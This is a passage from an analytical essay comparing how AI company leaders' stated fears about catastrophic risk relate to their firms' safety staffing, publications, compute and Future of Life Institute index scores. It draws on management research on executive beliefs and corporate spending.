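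Hiring probably can't explain the reversal. OpenAI would have had to expand its safety staff from 15 to 200 in six months, while Anthropic and DeepMind together went from 70 to 170. More likely, the two counts include different jobs. A broad definition of safety would include product safety staff, and OpenAI needs many of them because of ChatGPT.

Suppose OpenAI has 60 people in technical safety research and 140 in product safety, while Anthropic has 80 and 50. (These numbers are invented, but they fit Olson's total if DeepMind has the remaining 40.) Anthropic then has more people in technical safety research (80 to 60), but OpenAI has more safety staff overall if product safety counts (200 to 130).

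The choice of count affects whether more worried leaders appear to hire more safety staff. Amodei has expressed concern more consistently than Altman, so a researcher using the 2025 estimate would find that belief and staffing go together at these two companies, while one using Olson's count would find the opposite. The narrower definition suits a study of catastrophic risk better, but the only numbers based on it are the rougher guesses.

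### Headcount or share

OpenAI is also the bigger company, which suggests comparing the share of employees who work on safety instead of the number. According to Olson's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), Anthropic had about 2,000 employees in February 2026 and OpenAI had twice as many. If 200 of OpenAI's 4,000 employees worked on safety, the share would be 5%.

Anthropic would need 100 safety staff to match OpenAI's share on the broader count. If 30 of the 170 people at Anthropic and DeepMind work at DeepMind, as in the 2025 estimate, Anthropic has the other 140 and a safety share of 7%. If the two companies have 85 each, Anthropic's share is a little over 4%. Without knowing how the 170 divide, nobody can tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI has the larger share on this count. On the narrower count, Anthropic's share is larger, since its 40 people are 2% of its workforce and OpenAI's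 15 are about 0.4%.

The share of a company's employees who work on safety can also change for reasons unrelated to safety, such as hiring more salespeople. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales and related roles grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If Anthropic had 140 safety staff among 2,000 employees and then hired 1,000 salespeople, its safety share would fall from 7% to under 5%, although no safety researcher had left and Amodei was as worried about catastrophic risk as before.

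Dividing by research staff instead of all staff would avoid this and is probably the best way to measure how a leader weighs safety against more powerful AI. But outsiders would then also have to count the other researchers, whose job titles are just as unhelpful. Even with inside knowledge, it is hard to separate safety research from other research. Shah told Wiblin that the kind of alignment research he favours, which looks for problems in current models and the next few, closely resembles research on making models more capable. Reclassifying a single team from safety to other research would shrink the safety group and enlarge the group it is compared with.

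Google and Meta present a further difficulty because their AI laboratories belong to much larger businesses. Google has about 183,000 employees, according to Olson. Thirty safety researchers are less than 0.02% of that, a share that reflects the size of Google's other businesses more than Hassabis's beliefs. Counting only DeepMind's staff is fairer but leaves out anyone elsewhere in Google who works on the safety of its AI products. The Future of Life Institute describes a similar arrangement at the Chinese company Alibaba, which has one safety team for its Qwen models and also relies on a company-wide security team.

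### Job adverts

Job adverts are an attractive source for outsiders because they are public and dated. Denain and Hutcheson collected the open roles at several AI companies in early March 2026. Research roles made up 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, but the published breakdown has no separate category for safety.

The numbers are small. OpenAI was advertising 21 jobs connected with designing its own chips, about 3% of its total, so it must have had around 700 openings, with about 50 in research. If a fifth of the research openings were in safety, that would be ten adverts, and a single new team could double the number.

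Job adverts are also a poor guide to how many people a company employs or will hire. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and one advert can lead to ten hires or none. A company that has just lost half its safety researchers may advertise more safety jobs than one that has kept all of them. DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI at the end of 2025, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview with Shah, but its safety team is much older than Anthropic and may have had fewer places to fill.

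Job adverts are more useful for following one company over time. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise, so a researcher could check whether adverts for safety jobs follow public attention, as we would expect if they were a form of signalling, or worrying discoveries inside the company. However, the archive covers only two of the five companies, and a company can easily advertise a job that it doesn't intend to fill.

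### Publications

Another approach is to measure how much of a company's published research is about safety. One analysis covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in DeepMind's publications index, which goes back only to 2023. The author gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that each was about safety, capabilities (making AI more powerful) or something else. A title counted as safety if the model put that probability above 50%. The author then fitted a curve to each company's results to see how its share of safety publications had changed.

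Anthropic's share had clearly fallen, which the author called the biggest surprise in the data. OpenAI's was rising and looked better than the company's reputation would suggest, while DeepMind's had risen slightly. The margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the ranking was uncertain. The author suggested that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their recent output might rank them equally.

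The fall at Anthropic may only reflect where the company publishes its work. A reader pointed out that the analysis had apparently used Anthropic's main research page and missed its separate alignment blog, which carries many safety posts that appear nowhere else, including work on detecting lies and on making models more honest. If Anthropic put more of its safety research on that blog over time, the share on the main page would fall even if the company was doing as much safety research as before. The author accepted the criticism and planned a new version, which would also need to account for OpenAI's alignment blog, which OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute it had launched in December 2025.

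A commenter made a more basic criticism, arguing that publications can't answer the question at all. The commenter wanted to know how much of the work on the most advanced language models goes to safety, and companies publish little of that work. They are far more willing to publish safety research than methods for improving their best models. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to Gemini, which lowers safety's share of its publications but reveals little about its priorities. The author wondered whether companies would at least publish successful capabilities research after six months or so. The commenter replied that the leading companies rarely share it, and that a meaningful answer would require private data.

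An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a company completes 200 research projects a year, of which 20 are about safety. It publishes all 20 of these and 10 of the others, so two-thirds of its publications are about safety, although only a tenth of its research is. The next year it does the same research but publishes 40 of the other projects to attract customers. Safety falls to a third of its publications, and a reader of its blog might think the company had lost interest in it. According to the analysis, Anthropic's product teams may likewise just have become more vocal.

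Counting titles also gives a short blog post the same weight as a paper that took ten people a year. Weighting each publication by its number of authors would help a little, as the analyst noted, but it would still leave out unpublished work, so the commenter's objection still seems decisive for comparisons between companies.

### Computing power and money

Researchers who study large models need a lot of computing power, and a big safety team without any would achieve little. The share of a company's computing power that goes to safety may therefore be a better measure of its priorities than the size of its safety team. Outsiders know very little about that share, apart from a pledge OpenAI made in 2023.

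Even with better disclosure, it would still be unclear what to count. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it uses one of its most advanced reasoning models, at maximum effort, to monitor the AI coding agents its staff use. The monitor reads everything the agents write, including their reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that may conflict with a user's intentions or break company rules. Such a system can use a lot of computing power but need few people to run it, so it would add almost nothing to a count of OpenAI's safety staff even if it added a lot to the computing power used for safety.

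Safety teams' share of computing power can also fall while the amount they get rises. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. If spending on computing for its safety teams tripled each year, it would be nine times as large after two years, but its share of the total would have fallen by almost half.

AI agents also make headcount harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling about every month. More use doesn't mean proportionally more research, and safety researchers may use agents less than their colleagues do. Still, 40 people with agents in late 2026 can probably do more than 40 people could in September 2025, so counts from different years aren't fully comparable.

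Total spending on safety includes staff and computing. Salaries are tiny compared with the computing bill, so the total depends almost entirely on how much computing power the safety teams get, which is the figure outsiders know least about.

Some of the money also goes outside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and would invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. The resilience work includes support for independent testing and basic safety research. A count of OpenAI's staff would leave out the outside researchers it pays for. A strict count would also leave out Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who moved to the foundation to lead this work.

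## Comparing leaders' views with safety practice across companies

The safety headcounts are too uncertain to support a comparison on their own, so the table also includes Summer 2026 scores from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which covers all five companies and assesses much more than staffing. The scores appear beside the leaders' views, the September 2025 estimate of technical safety staff, and the Institute's count of safety papers from 2023 to May 2026 that are relevant to extreme risks.

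| Company | Leaders' stated views | Technical safety staff | Safety papers | Index score (out of 4.3) | Existential-safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: worried for a decade, wants binding rules | 40 | 46 | 2.66 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: worried; Pichai, above him, much less so | 30 | 40 | 2.01 | D |
| OpenAI | Altman: worried, but his tone changes | 15 | 28 | 2.28 | D+ |
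| Meta | Zuckerberg: mostly unworried; Wang: more worried | 5 | 9 | 1.32 | F |
| xAI | Musk: has warned of extinction since 2014 | Not listed | 0 | 0.65 | F |

The first four rows roughly fit the idea that more worried leaders run more careful companies, but xAI's row doesn't fit at all. Mistral fits well because its chief executive dismisses extreme risks and its score of 0.33 was the lowest of the nine companies in the index.

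The staff and paper columns put the companies in the same order, but they are not fully independent measures. The staff estimate relied partly on what the big companies had published about safety, so a company with many papers would tend to get a high headcount. The order by papers also varies from year to year. In 2024 OpenAI published 12 of these papers, one more than either Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

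The existential-safety grade is the index's best guide to a company's priorities on catastrophic risk. It covers the company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of the models its own staff use, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers found no explicit strategy for controlling such AI at any of the top three companies, which did better than the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Google DeepMind, for example, has a fund that gives outside safety researchers $5 million to $15 million a year, while the Institute found no such programme at Meta or xAI.

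The reviewers gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a D for existential safety, although Amodei has warned of catastrophic risk more consistently than Altman. On the Institute's scale, a D means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans.

### How the panel grades

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence from company documents, news reports and the survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards, so it was possible for every company to fail. Not every expert graded every domain.

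An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0. The Institute averages the experts' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. It doesn't tell the experts how to weigh the indicators within a domain, so one expert might give the most weight to a company's published plans and another to its research.

The overall score weights all six domains equally, so it mixes catastrophic risk with everyday product safety. Meta got a D- for current harms, and one reviewer cited its record on children's safety and a $375 million jury finding. Neither has much to do with whether Zuckerberg thinks AI could escape human control. A company with a safe chatbot and no plan for superintelligence could get the same overall score as a company with a good plan and a less safe chatbot.

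The Institute also admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. If xAI had forty safety researchers and never mentioned them, its score would probably be about the same. Because the individual experts' grades are confidential, outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed, or whether the 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is meaningful.

### A correlation worked by hand

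A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a researcher ranks the companies by concern in the order Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI. A researcher who scores companies instead of people might put xAI last despite Musk's warnings, because the Future of Life Institute notes that the company's own communications don't discuss extreme risks. Another researcher might rely on Musk's warnings and move xAI up to second. The table compares both rankings with the order of the index scores.

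| Company | Rank by score | Concern rank, xAI last | Difference squared | Concern rank, xAI second | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | | | 2 | | 14 |

The correlation is 1 − (6 × total) / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of companies. For five companies, n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120. With xAI last, the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, which is very strong. With xAI second, it is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3, which is weak.

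The correlation between leaders' views and safety practice depends on where xAI is ranked for its leader's views, and that depends on how sincere Elon Musk is judged to be. With the companies' safety practices held the same, the correlation is 0.8 if xAI is ranked fourth, 0.5 if it is third, and −0.1 if it is first, where someone who relied on the 2023 pause letter might put it. Leaving xAI out because people disagree about its rank also gives 0.8, but based on only four companies.

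Even a correlation of 0.9 is weak evidence with only five companies, which can be ranked in 120 different orders. One order matches the concern ranking exactly and four differ from it only by swapping two neighbours, so five orders give a correlation of 0.9 or higher. Another five give −0.9 or lower. If belief and practice were unrelated, the chance of a correlation at least this strong in either direction would be 10 in 120, a two-sided p-value of about 0.08. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, which here would require a perfect match or a perfect reversal (2 in 120, or about 0.02).

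The staff and paper columns match the first concern ranking perfectly if xAI's absence from the staff estimate counts as zero. But the small p-value for that match would be misleading, because it is valid only if the researcher chose the ranking and the outcome in advance, and here there are several defensible rankings and at least four outcomes to try. Moving xAI to second place also cuts the correlation with the paper counts from 1 to 0.4, and OpenAI probably ranks ahead of Anthropic on Olson's broader staff count.

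Adding other companies from the index can raise or lower the correlation. With Mistral as the sixth and least worried company, it rises from 0.9 to 0.94. But it would be cherry-picking to add Mistral and leave out Z.ai, which scored only 0.88 on the index even though its chief executive signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The heads of the first five companies apparently didn't sign. If that signature makes Z.ai's chief executive the most concerned of the seven, the correlation across all seven companies falls to 0.61.

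### Do the graders reward warnings?

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, has organised open letters about AI risk and launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026. The panel is independent of the Institute, but some of its members are campaigners too. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, initiated the 2023 extinction statement, and Sneha Revanur runs a youth organisation that lobbies for AI regulation. These campaigners may know the subject best, but they may also judge a company more favourably if its leader shares their fears.

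Some of the marks also depend directly on what leaders say. One indicator in the information-sharing domain measures whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and how often, specifically and prominently they do so. On the Future of Life Institute's grading scale, an A in that domain involves advocating stronger safety standards in public, and a D involves messaging that "downplays risks or discourages stronger oversight". Because leaders' warnings count toward these scores, any correlation between the two partly reflects that overlap.

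But the direct effect is too small to explain the 0.9. Information sharing is one of six domains, so a change of one letter grade there moves the overall score by about 0.17 points, and the smallest gap between the five companies is 0.27. Recalculating the scores from the published letter grades without that domain leaves the five companies in the same order.

It is harder to rule out that leaders' statements influenced the experts indirectly, because every expert received the full set of evidence, including pages of quotations from the leaders. A reviewer impressed by Amodei's essays might have given Anthropic the benefit of the doubt on governance as well. The paper counts avoid most of this problem because a leader's expressed concern doesn't add to them, but someone still had to decide which papers counted as safety research.

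### What leaders say and what their companies do

The panel's distrust of leaders' words is notable given this possible bias. One of the index's main findings is that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ from how their companies act commercially and on legislation. The Future of Life Institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

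The gap between what leaders say and what their companies do differs across the three companies. Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks about the danger, but Google does the lobbying and is "largely uncooperative on policy". Little of what xAI says or does reflects Musk's personal warnings. At OpenAI, the reviewers objected mostly to the company's shifting positions on state laws and its connection with Leading the Future.

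This finding concerns the gap between leaders' words and their companies' conduct, so it is compatible with a rank correlation of 0.9, which reflects only how similarly the companies are ordered on the two measures. If every company did half of what its leader's speeches implied, the company with the most worried leader would still be the most careful, and the rank correlation would be perfect.

The finding leaves out Anthropic, which may be too generous. According to the Institute's own evidence sheet, Amodei's warnings got sharper while the company's commitments got weaker. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* adds that he worries about undemocratic countries with large data centres but lets such countries invest in Anthropic. It also notes that he wants strong governance of AI companies while reportedly planning a share sale that would weaken Anthropic's governance.

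Other companies have also retreated from promises to pause, as Anthropic did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the trend as a sign that the industry's voluntary safety system was eroding. In the first version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind said it would pause development in some circumstances. In the second it said that it might, and the current version makes no such commitment. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky system without comparable safeguards. Meta replaced a rule to stop at the most dangerous level with one to "develop with mitigations".

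Amodei, Hassabis, Altman and Zuckerberg disagree about how dangerous AI is, but their companies all moved in the same direction on pausing. Differences in belief can't explain a change all four companies made. Competition, which they all face, is a more likely cause.

### Other differences between the companies

Even a dependable correlation of 0.9 wouldn't show that belief was responsible, because the companies differ in many other ways.

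Ownership and revenue predict the top of the ranking at least as well as leaders' beliefs do. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the two highest scores, both earn most of their revenue from selling AI, and both are public benefit corporations, a legal form that commits a company to a public purpose as well as profit. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, and xAI belongs to a rocket company. These differences would also explain why OpenAI scored higher than Google DeepMind, which the ranking by leaders' concern fails to predict.

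A laboratory's score can also be a poor guide to its leader's beliefs when it has a parent company. Hassabis doesn't set Google's position on legislation, but his laboratory loses marks for it. If he ran an independent company with the same staff and held the same opinions, it might score higher.

A company's age may matter because safety teams take time to build. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, while xAI started in 2023 and Meta's current AI division in 2025. But age can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic published seven of the safety papers in 2023, about two years after its founding, while xAI published none in its first three years.

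A very large company can afford the lawyers and compliance staff who write policies that earn marks in the index, but only a tiny share of its staff work on safety, and that share can change with hiring or layoffs elsewhere in the business. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* puts a planned cut of more than 15,000 jobs at Meta at around 20% of its staff, which would raise the share working on safety by a quarter if no safety staff were cut.

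Lawsuits could lead a company to expand its safety team while lowering its safety score. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, using a template from New Mexico's case against Meta. Such lawsuits give a company a reason to hire product safety staff, but the harms behind them also lower its grade for current harms.

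Including belief, there are six possible explanations for five scores. The usual remedy is to hold the other factors constant statistically, but there are too few companies for this. A formula with a constant and four factors can almost always reproduce five scores exactly, even if one factor is irrelevant, such as the length of the company's name, so a perfect fit would not show which factors affect the scores.

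Another approach is to compare two companies that differ only in their leaders' beliefs. Google and Meta come closest, since both are huge, depend on advertising and face lawsuits over harm to users. Hassabis is more worried than Zuckerberg, and Google DeepMind scored 2.01 to Meta's 1.32, as expected if leaders' beliefs influence safety practice. But DeepMind's much longer history could also explain the gap, and so could Pichai's beliefs, if his are the ones that matter at Google.

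Studying more companies would help, but researchers would still have to decide which factors to hold constant. Anthropic's founders chose its legal structure, perhaps because they feared what an ordinary company would do with powerful AI. If so, their beliefs affect the company's practice partly through that structure, and a study that held it constant would understate their effect. Google, by contrast, was selling advertising long before it bought DeepMind, so its business model can't be a result of Hassabis's fears.

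## How an executive's beliefs can turn into spending

A chief executive who becomes more afraid of AI won't employ more safety researchers unless he also concludes that safety research would help, makes it a priority, and moves money and computing power to it. Managers then have to approve new posts and fill them. A comparison of five AI companies shows only the leaders' beliefs and the size of the safety teams. Management researchers have studied thousands of other companies, and some of their work is relevant to the steps in between.

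### From fear to filled posts

How much a leader wants to spend on safety should depend less on how big he thinks the danger is than on how much he thinks the spending would reduce it. Suppose one leader puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% but believes that a hundred more safety researchers would only bring it down to 19.9%, because the problem is too hard or because a careless rival will probably cause the catastrophe anyway. Another puts the chance at 2% and believes that the same hundred people would bring it down to 1%. The second leader has ten times as much reason to hire, even though he is less worried, because he expects the researchers to lower the risk by a full percentage point rather than a tenth of one. Interviewers usually ask only how big the danger is, so even an honest p(doom) leaves out how much the leader thinks safety spending would reduce it.

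A leader who wants more safety research has to find computing power for it as well as salaries. The teams that train and sell the next model want the same chips, and owners may favor those teams because they can promise revenue. Even if the owners don't interfere, a leader who gives a tenth of his computing power to safety while his rivals give almost none may worry about falling behind and losing both customers and influence over how the rest of the industry behaves.

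Subordinates then decide what the money buys. In a company with thousands of employees, research managers choose the new researchers, and they may use a safety budget for work they already wanted to do, such as safety research that also helps to sell the product. Conversely, a worried manager under an unworried chief executive may hire people to study deception in AI models and describe their work as improving reliability.

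There may also be too few people to hire. The September 2025 estimate put technical safety staff across the field at about 620 full-time equivalents, so a company that wanted a hundred more experienced people would have to recruit about a sixth of them. It could retrain researchers from other fields, but they would need experienced supervisors.

A safety team may grow by much less than the company's leader wants. In a hypothetical case, a leader wants 100 more safety researchers, and his finance chief agrees to pay for 60. Managers open 50 posts and fill 30 of them within a year, while 15 existing staff leave. The team has grown by 15, and an outsider who counts its members might conclude that the leader was never very worried.

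The same thing happens to correlations, which multiply along the chain if each step depends only on the one before it. The four links run from belief to priority, priority to budget, budget to approved posts, and approved posts to filled ones. With a correlation of 0.7 at every link, belief and staffing would correlate at 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. To get the 0.9 that appeared when xAI ranked last for concern, every link would need a correlation of about 0.97, and few organisations follow their leaders that closely. That 0.9 was for the Future of Life Institute's scores, which cover more than staffing but also depend on subordinates and budgets. A correlation of 0.9 is therefore a little too high for direct allocation alone, and chance, biased scoring or selection would have to be raising it.

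### Does it matter who is in charge?

Upper echelons theory holds that executives' personal outlooks affect what their companies do. *Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984) proposed that managers' backgrounds partly predict a company's strategy and performance. *Upper echelons theory* (Hambrick, 2007) restated the mechanism by which executives' experiences, values and personalities affect how they interpret a situation, and therefore what they choose. Two leaders could therefore read the same report about a misbehaving AI model and disagree about whether the behavior is a warning or a bug.

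This is hard to test because a cautious company may have a cautious boss without the boss having caused the caution. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, dealt with part of the problem by following managers who changed jobs. They fitted equations of the form

y = α + γ + βX + λ + ε

where y is some policy of the company, such as its research spending, α is the effect of the year, γ is a fixed effect for the company, X stands for changing circumstances such as size and cash flow, λ is a fixed effect for the manager, and ε is whatever remains. If a manager spends his whole career at one company, nobody can separate his λ from the company's γ. If he moves and the new company starts to behave like the old one, that looks like his personal style.

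The sample covered about 600 large American companies and slightly more than 500 managers from 1969 to 1999, and each manager had to spend at least three years at each company. Adding the managers to the equations raised the share of variation explained (adjusted R²) by more than four percentage points on average. The increase was five points for research and development, the closest thing in the data to safety research, and 11 for the number of acquisitions. When a manager's first company carried one per cent more debt than expected, the second tended to carry about half a per cent more than expected. The changes came after the manager arrived, with hardly any sign of them in the three years before.

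Bertrand and Schoar didn't claim to have measured a causal effect, since companies don't pick their managers at random. For example, a board that has already decided to buy competitors may look for a manager who favors acquisitions.

Twenty years later, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to repeat the study and got generally weaker results. They then created artificial data by randomly assigning managers to companies where they had never worked. Managers appeared to have about as much style in this data as in the real data, which suggests that much of the original result came from the statistical method. An equation with hundreds of manager effects has many chances to fit random variation, and a company's policies change slowly enough that almost any run of consecutive years will look distinctive.

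Another way around the problem is to study chief executives who leave for reasons unrelated to the company's performance. If chief executives impose their own styles, policies should shift unusually far after such departures. C. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce looked for these shifts in a panel of 8,615 American companies from 1990 to 2007, using departures due to death, ill health and, in some tests, ordinary retirement. In their summary, which Small (2011) posted as *Managers Who Lack Style*, they reported no significant sign of such shifts in companies' growth, investment, debt or profitability.

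The published version, *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013), adds that policies did change a lot after other departures, which the board might have arranged, and changed more when the board probably had many candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues take this to mean that executives do have their own styles, but that boards know a candidate's style when they hire. On this reading, the chief executive is partly a way of carrying out what the owners already wanted. A worried leader of an AI company would then run it carefully because the people who appointed him wanted a careful company.

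The newest study, *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026), complicates this. It covers 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012, compared with 109 deaths in the study by Fee's team. Of the 449 deaths, 152 were sudden, such as those from car accidents. Share prices fell by an average of about 1% in the four days around a sudden death, which could easily be chance. But they fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. Average profitability also hardly changed afterwards, but changes at individual companies varied much more than usual in both directions, and shareholders' first reaction predicted whether a company's profitability would rise or fall.

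So an average effect near zero can hide large effects that cancel out. Jenter and colleagues also found unusually large changes in sales growth, dividends and cash holdings after sudden deaths, which is some evidence that new leaders change policies as well as results. They suspect that suddenness matters because a long illness gives a company time to prepare, and the earlier study had combined sudden deaths with deaths after long illnesses. Similarly, if some leaders who worry about AI risk hire safety staff and others race to build AI first, the average effect of worry on safety staffing could be zero even though all of them acted on their fears.

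Strategy researchers have long disputed how much of the difference in companies' performance is due to the chief executive. Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that much of the measured effect could be luck. Suppose profits are random and every chief executive serves for five years. The average of five random years has a fifth of the variance of a single year, so chief executives would seem to explain about 20% of the variation in profits even if they had no effect. Quigley and Graffin (2017) replied with a method meant to avoid this, which gave an effect of about 22% in real data and 0.1% in random data. The real figure was close to what Timothy Quigley and Donald Hambrick had found two years earlier. But Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023) tested another technique that produces large effects. They found that a standard correction for the number of variables markedly shrank the chief executive's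 share, and that the results depended on which companies were in the sample. Even if 22% is right, it applies to financial performance, and a leader could matter a lot to profits and very little to safety staffing, or the other way round.

### Studies that measure beliefs

The research above compares executives with one another without measuring their beliefs. A smaller group of studies measures beliefs, or something close to them, and is more relevant to the question about AI leaders.

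*Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) uses a quarterly survey in which Duke University asks the finance chiefs of American companies how fast they expect earnings and capital spending to grow. When a company's finance chief expected earnings growth to be one percentage point higher, planned investment growth was about 0.4 points higher, and actual investment growth over the next year was about 0.6 points higher. The paper compares each company with itself at other times, so permanent differences in optimism between companies can't explain the result. The link remained after controlling for share prices, past profits and economic uncertainty.

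The expectations were also wrong in predictable ways, since finance chiefs seemed to assume that recent trends would continue, yet spending still followed these expectations. But expectations explained only about a tenth of the variation in individual companies' plans, and the plans could also affect the expectations, if a company that has decided to invest heavily expects to earn more as a result. Gennaioli and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain much, partly because new investment takes time to pay off, and partly because higher investment also went with finance chiefs' optimism about the American economy as a whole, which their own companies' plans are unlikely to cause.

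People are probably more candid about extinction in a survey that doesn't require their names than in an interview, but both record only what they say. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2004 manuscript, published 2005), Malmendier and Tate inferred chief executives' beliefs from what they did with their own money. The executives ran 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994 and received options to buy company shares at a fixed price. Their jobs and most of their wealth already depended on the company, so a careful person would cash in a profitable option fairly early. Malmendier and Tate classified those who repeatedly held on as overconfident. Waiting beat the S&P 500 share index only about 46% of the time, so these executives didn't seem to know something the market didn't.

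In their model, an overconfident chief executive overestimates the return on every investment by a proportion Δ. With an interest rate of zero, he should stop investing when the last dollar returns one dollar, but he continues until it returns 1/(1 + Δ) dollars. If he overestimates returns by 25%, he invests until the last dollar returns only 80 cents, if he has the cash. If he doesn't, he would have to sell new shares, which he is reluctant to do because he thinks the market undervalues them, so he holds back on investing until cash comes in.

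The data fitted this. For each extra dollar of cash flow, companies with overconfident leaders invested about 23 cents more than other companies did, and the difference was largest at the companies most dependent on selling shares. The researchers acknowledge that boards may have chosen some of these leaders for their confidence. But the study inferred leaders' beliefs from their behavior, separately from the spending those beliefs were supposed to explain, and research on AI leaders badly needs a similar measure. An equivalent for AI risk is hard to think of, because no investment pays out to someone who was right about human extinction in the way that a stock option rewards someone who was right about a company.

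Fears and hopes about profit also differ from concern for people outside the company. The closest study of such concern, by M. K. Chin, Donald Hambrick and Linda Treviño in 2013, compared the political views of 249 chief executives with their companies' records on social responsibility. It measured those views by political donations in the ten years before each person got the job, so the job can't have influenced the donations. Companies with liberal leaders improved their social records more than companies with conservative ones, and the difference was greater where the chief executive had more power. Liberals also kept up their efforts when profits were poor, while conservatives did more only when the company could afford it. This looks like direct allocation, which worried AI leaders might also practise. It could still be selection, because a board that wants a more responsible company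 may prefer a liberal. Ratings of social responsibility also give credit for policies that cost very little.

### Hurricanes that missed

The best evidence that perceived danger can change what a company does with its money comes from a study of hurricanes. In *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, Dessaint and Matray (2017) studied companies close to, but outside, an area that a hurricane had struck. These companies had suffered no damage, and the hurricane had not made another one more likely, because the frequency of hurricanes on the American mainland had shown no trend since 1850. Only how vividly managers could imagine a disaster should have changed. This is a natural experiment, an event that changes one factor for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

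Companies near the disaster increased their cash reserves by 1.1% of total assets, or about $15 million on average, compared with companies farther away. A company that a hurricane struck lost about $14 million in market value, so managers set aside roughly the cost of a direct hit, although the chance of one was only 6%. The extra cash built up over a year and was gone after about 21 months. Companies reacted the first and second time a hurricane passed nearby, but not after that.

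Inferring managers' fear from their companies' cash reserves alone would be circular, as would inferring Elon Musk's beliefs from the size of xAI's safety team. Dessaint and Matray had two other grounds for their inference. The companies did not choose where the hurricane went, and their official filings provided separate evidence of concern. When cash reserves were at their peak, nearby companies were 62% more likely than usual to mention hurricane risk in those filings, and the ones that mentioned it had raised their reserves three times as much as those that didn't. In this case at least, the managers who expressed more concern also set aside more cash.

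If fear of an AI incident fades as quickly as fear of a hurricane did, it may not last long enough for a company to build a safety team. A finance chief can build up cash within months, but building a safety team takes longer, especially if managers have to train people. A leader shaken by an incident such as the OpenAI-Hugging Face attack might approve fifty posts and lose interest before managers have filled half of them. The comparison isn't exact. Unlike a hurricane, an AI incident can provide real information about future danger, so a leader who stays worried after one may simply have learned from it.

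Shareholders react to disasters too. Fich and Xu (2025), in *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*, examined 357,649 votes that investment funds cast on environmental proposals between 2006 and 2020. Funds headquartered in an area hit by a hurricane became more likely to support such proposals at companies the hurricane had not touched. After a frightening AI incident, a leader may want a larger safety budget just as his investors become willing to pay for one. If the safety team grows, it will be hard to tell whether the leader's fear or the investors' fear was the cause.

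### Policies adopted for show

Executives can also announce a policy and not carry it out. James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied this in the 1990s at several hundred of the largest American corporations. In a 1994 paper, they found that many companies had adopted long-term pay plans meant to tie executives' rewards to shareholders' interests, but had made little or no use of them. In a 2001 paper, they found that companies were more likely to announce share buybacks and then not carry them out when the chief executive had power over the board.

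This complicates the finding by Chin's team that powerful leaders act more on their values, because power also makes it easier for a leader to get away with not following through on a belief. Anyone measuring AI safety teams should therefore count the people working on them and the computing power they actually receive, and give little weight to the announcement of a team.

### How free each AI leader is

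A leader's beliefs can affect spending only as far as the leader is free to act on them. Owners, rivals, the law and staff can all restrict this freedom, which is usually called managerial discretion. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, argue that a chief executive's opinions should affect a company more when the chief executive makes more of the decisions alone. Stated beliefs should therefore match safety staffing most closely at the AI companies whose leaders are hardest to overrule.

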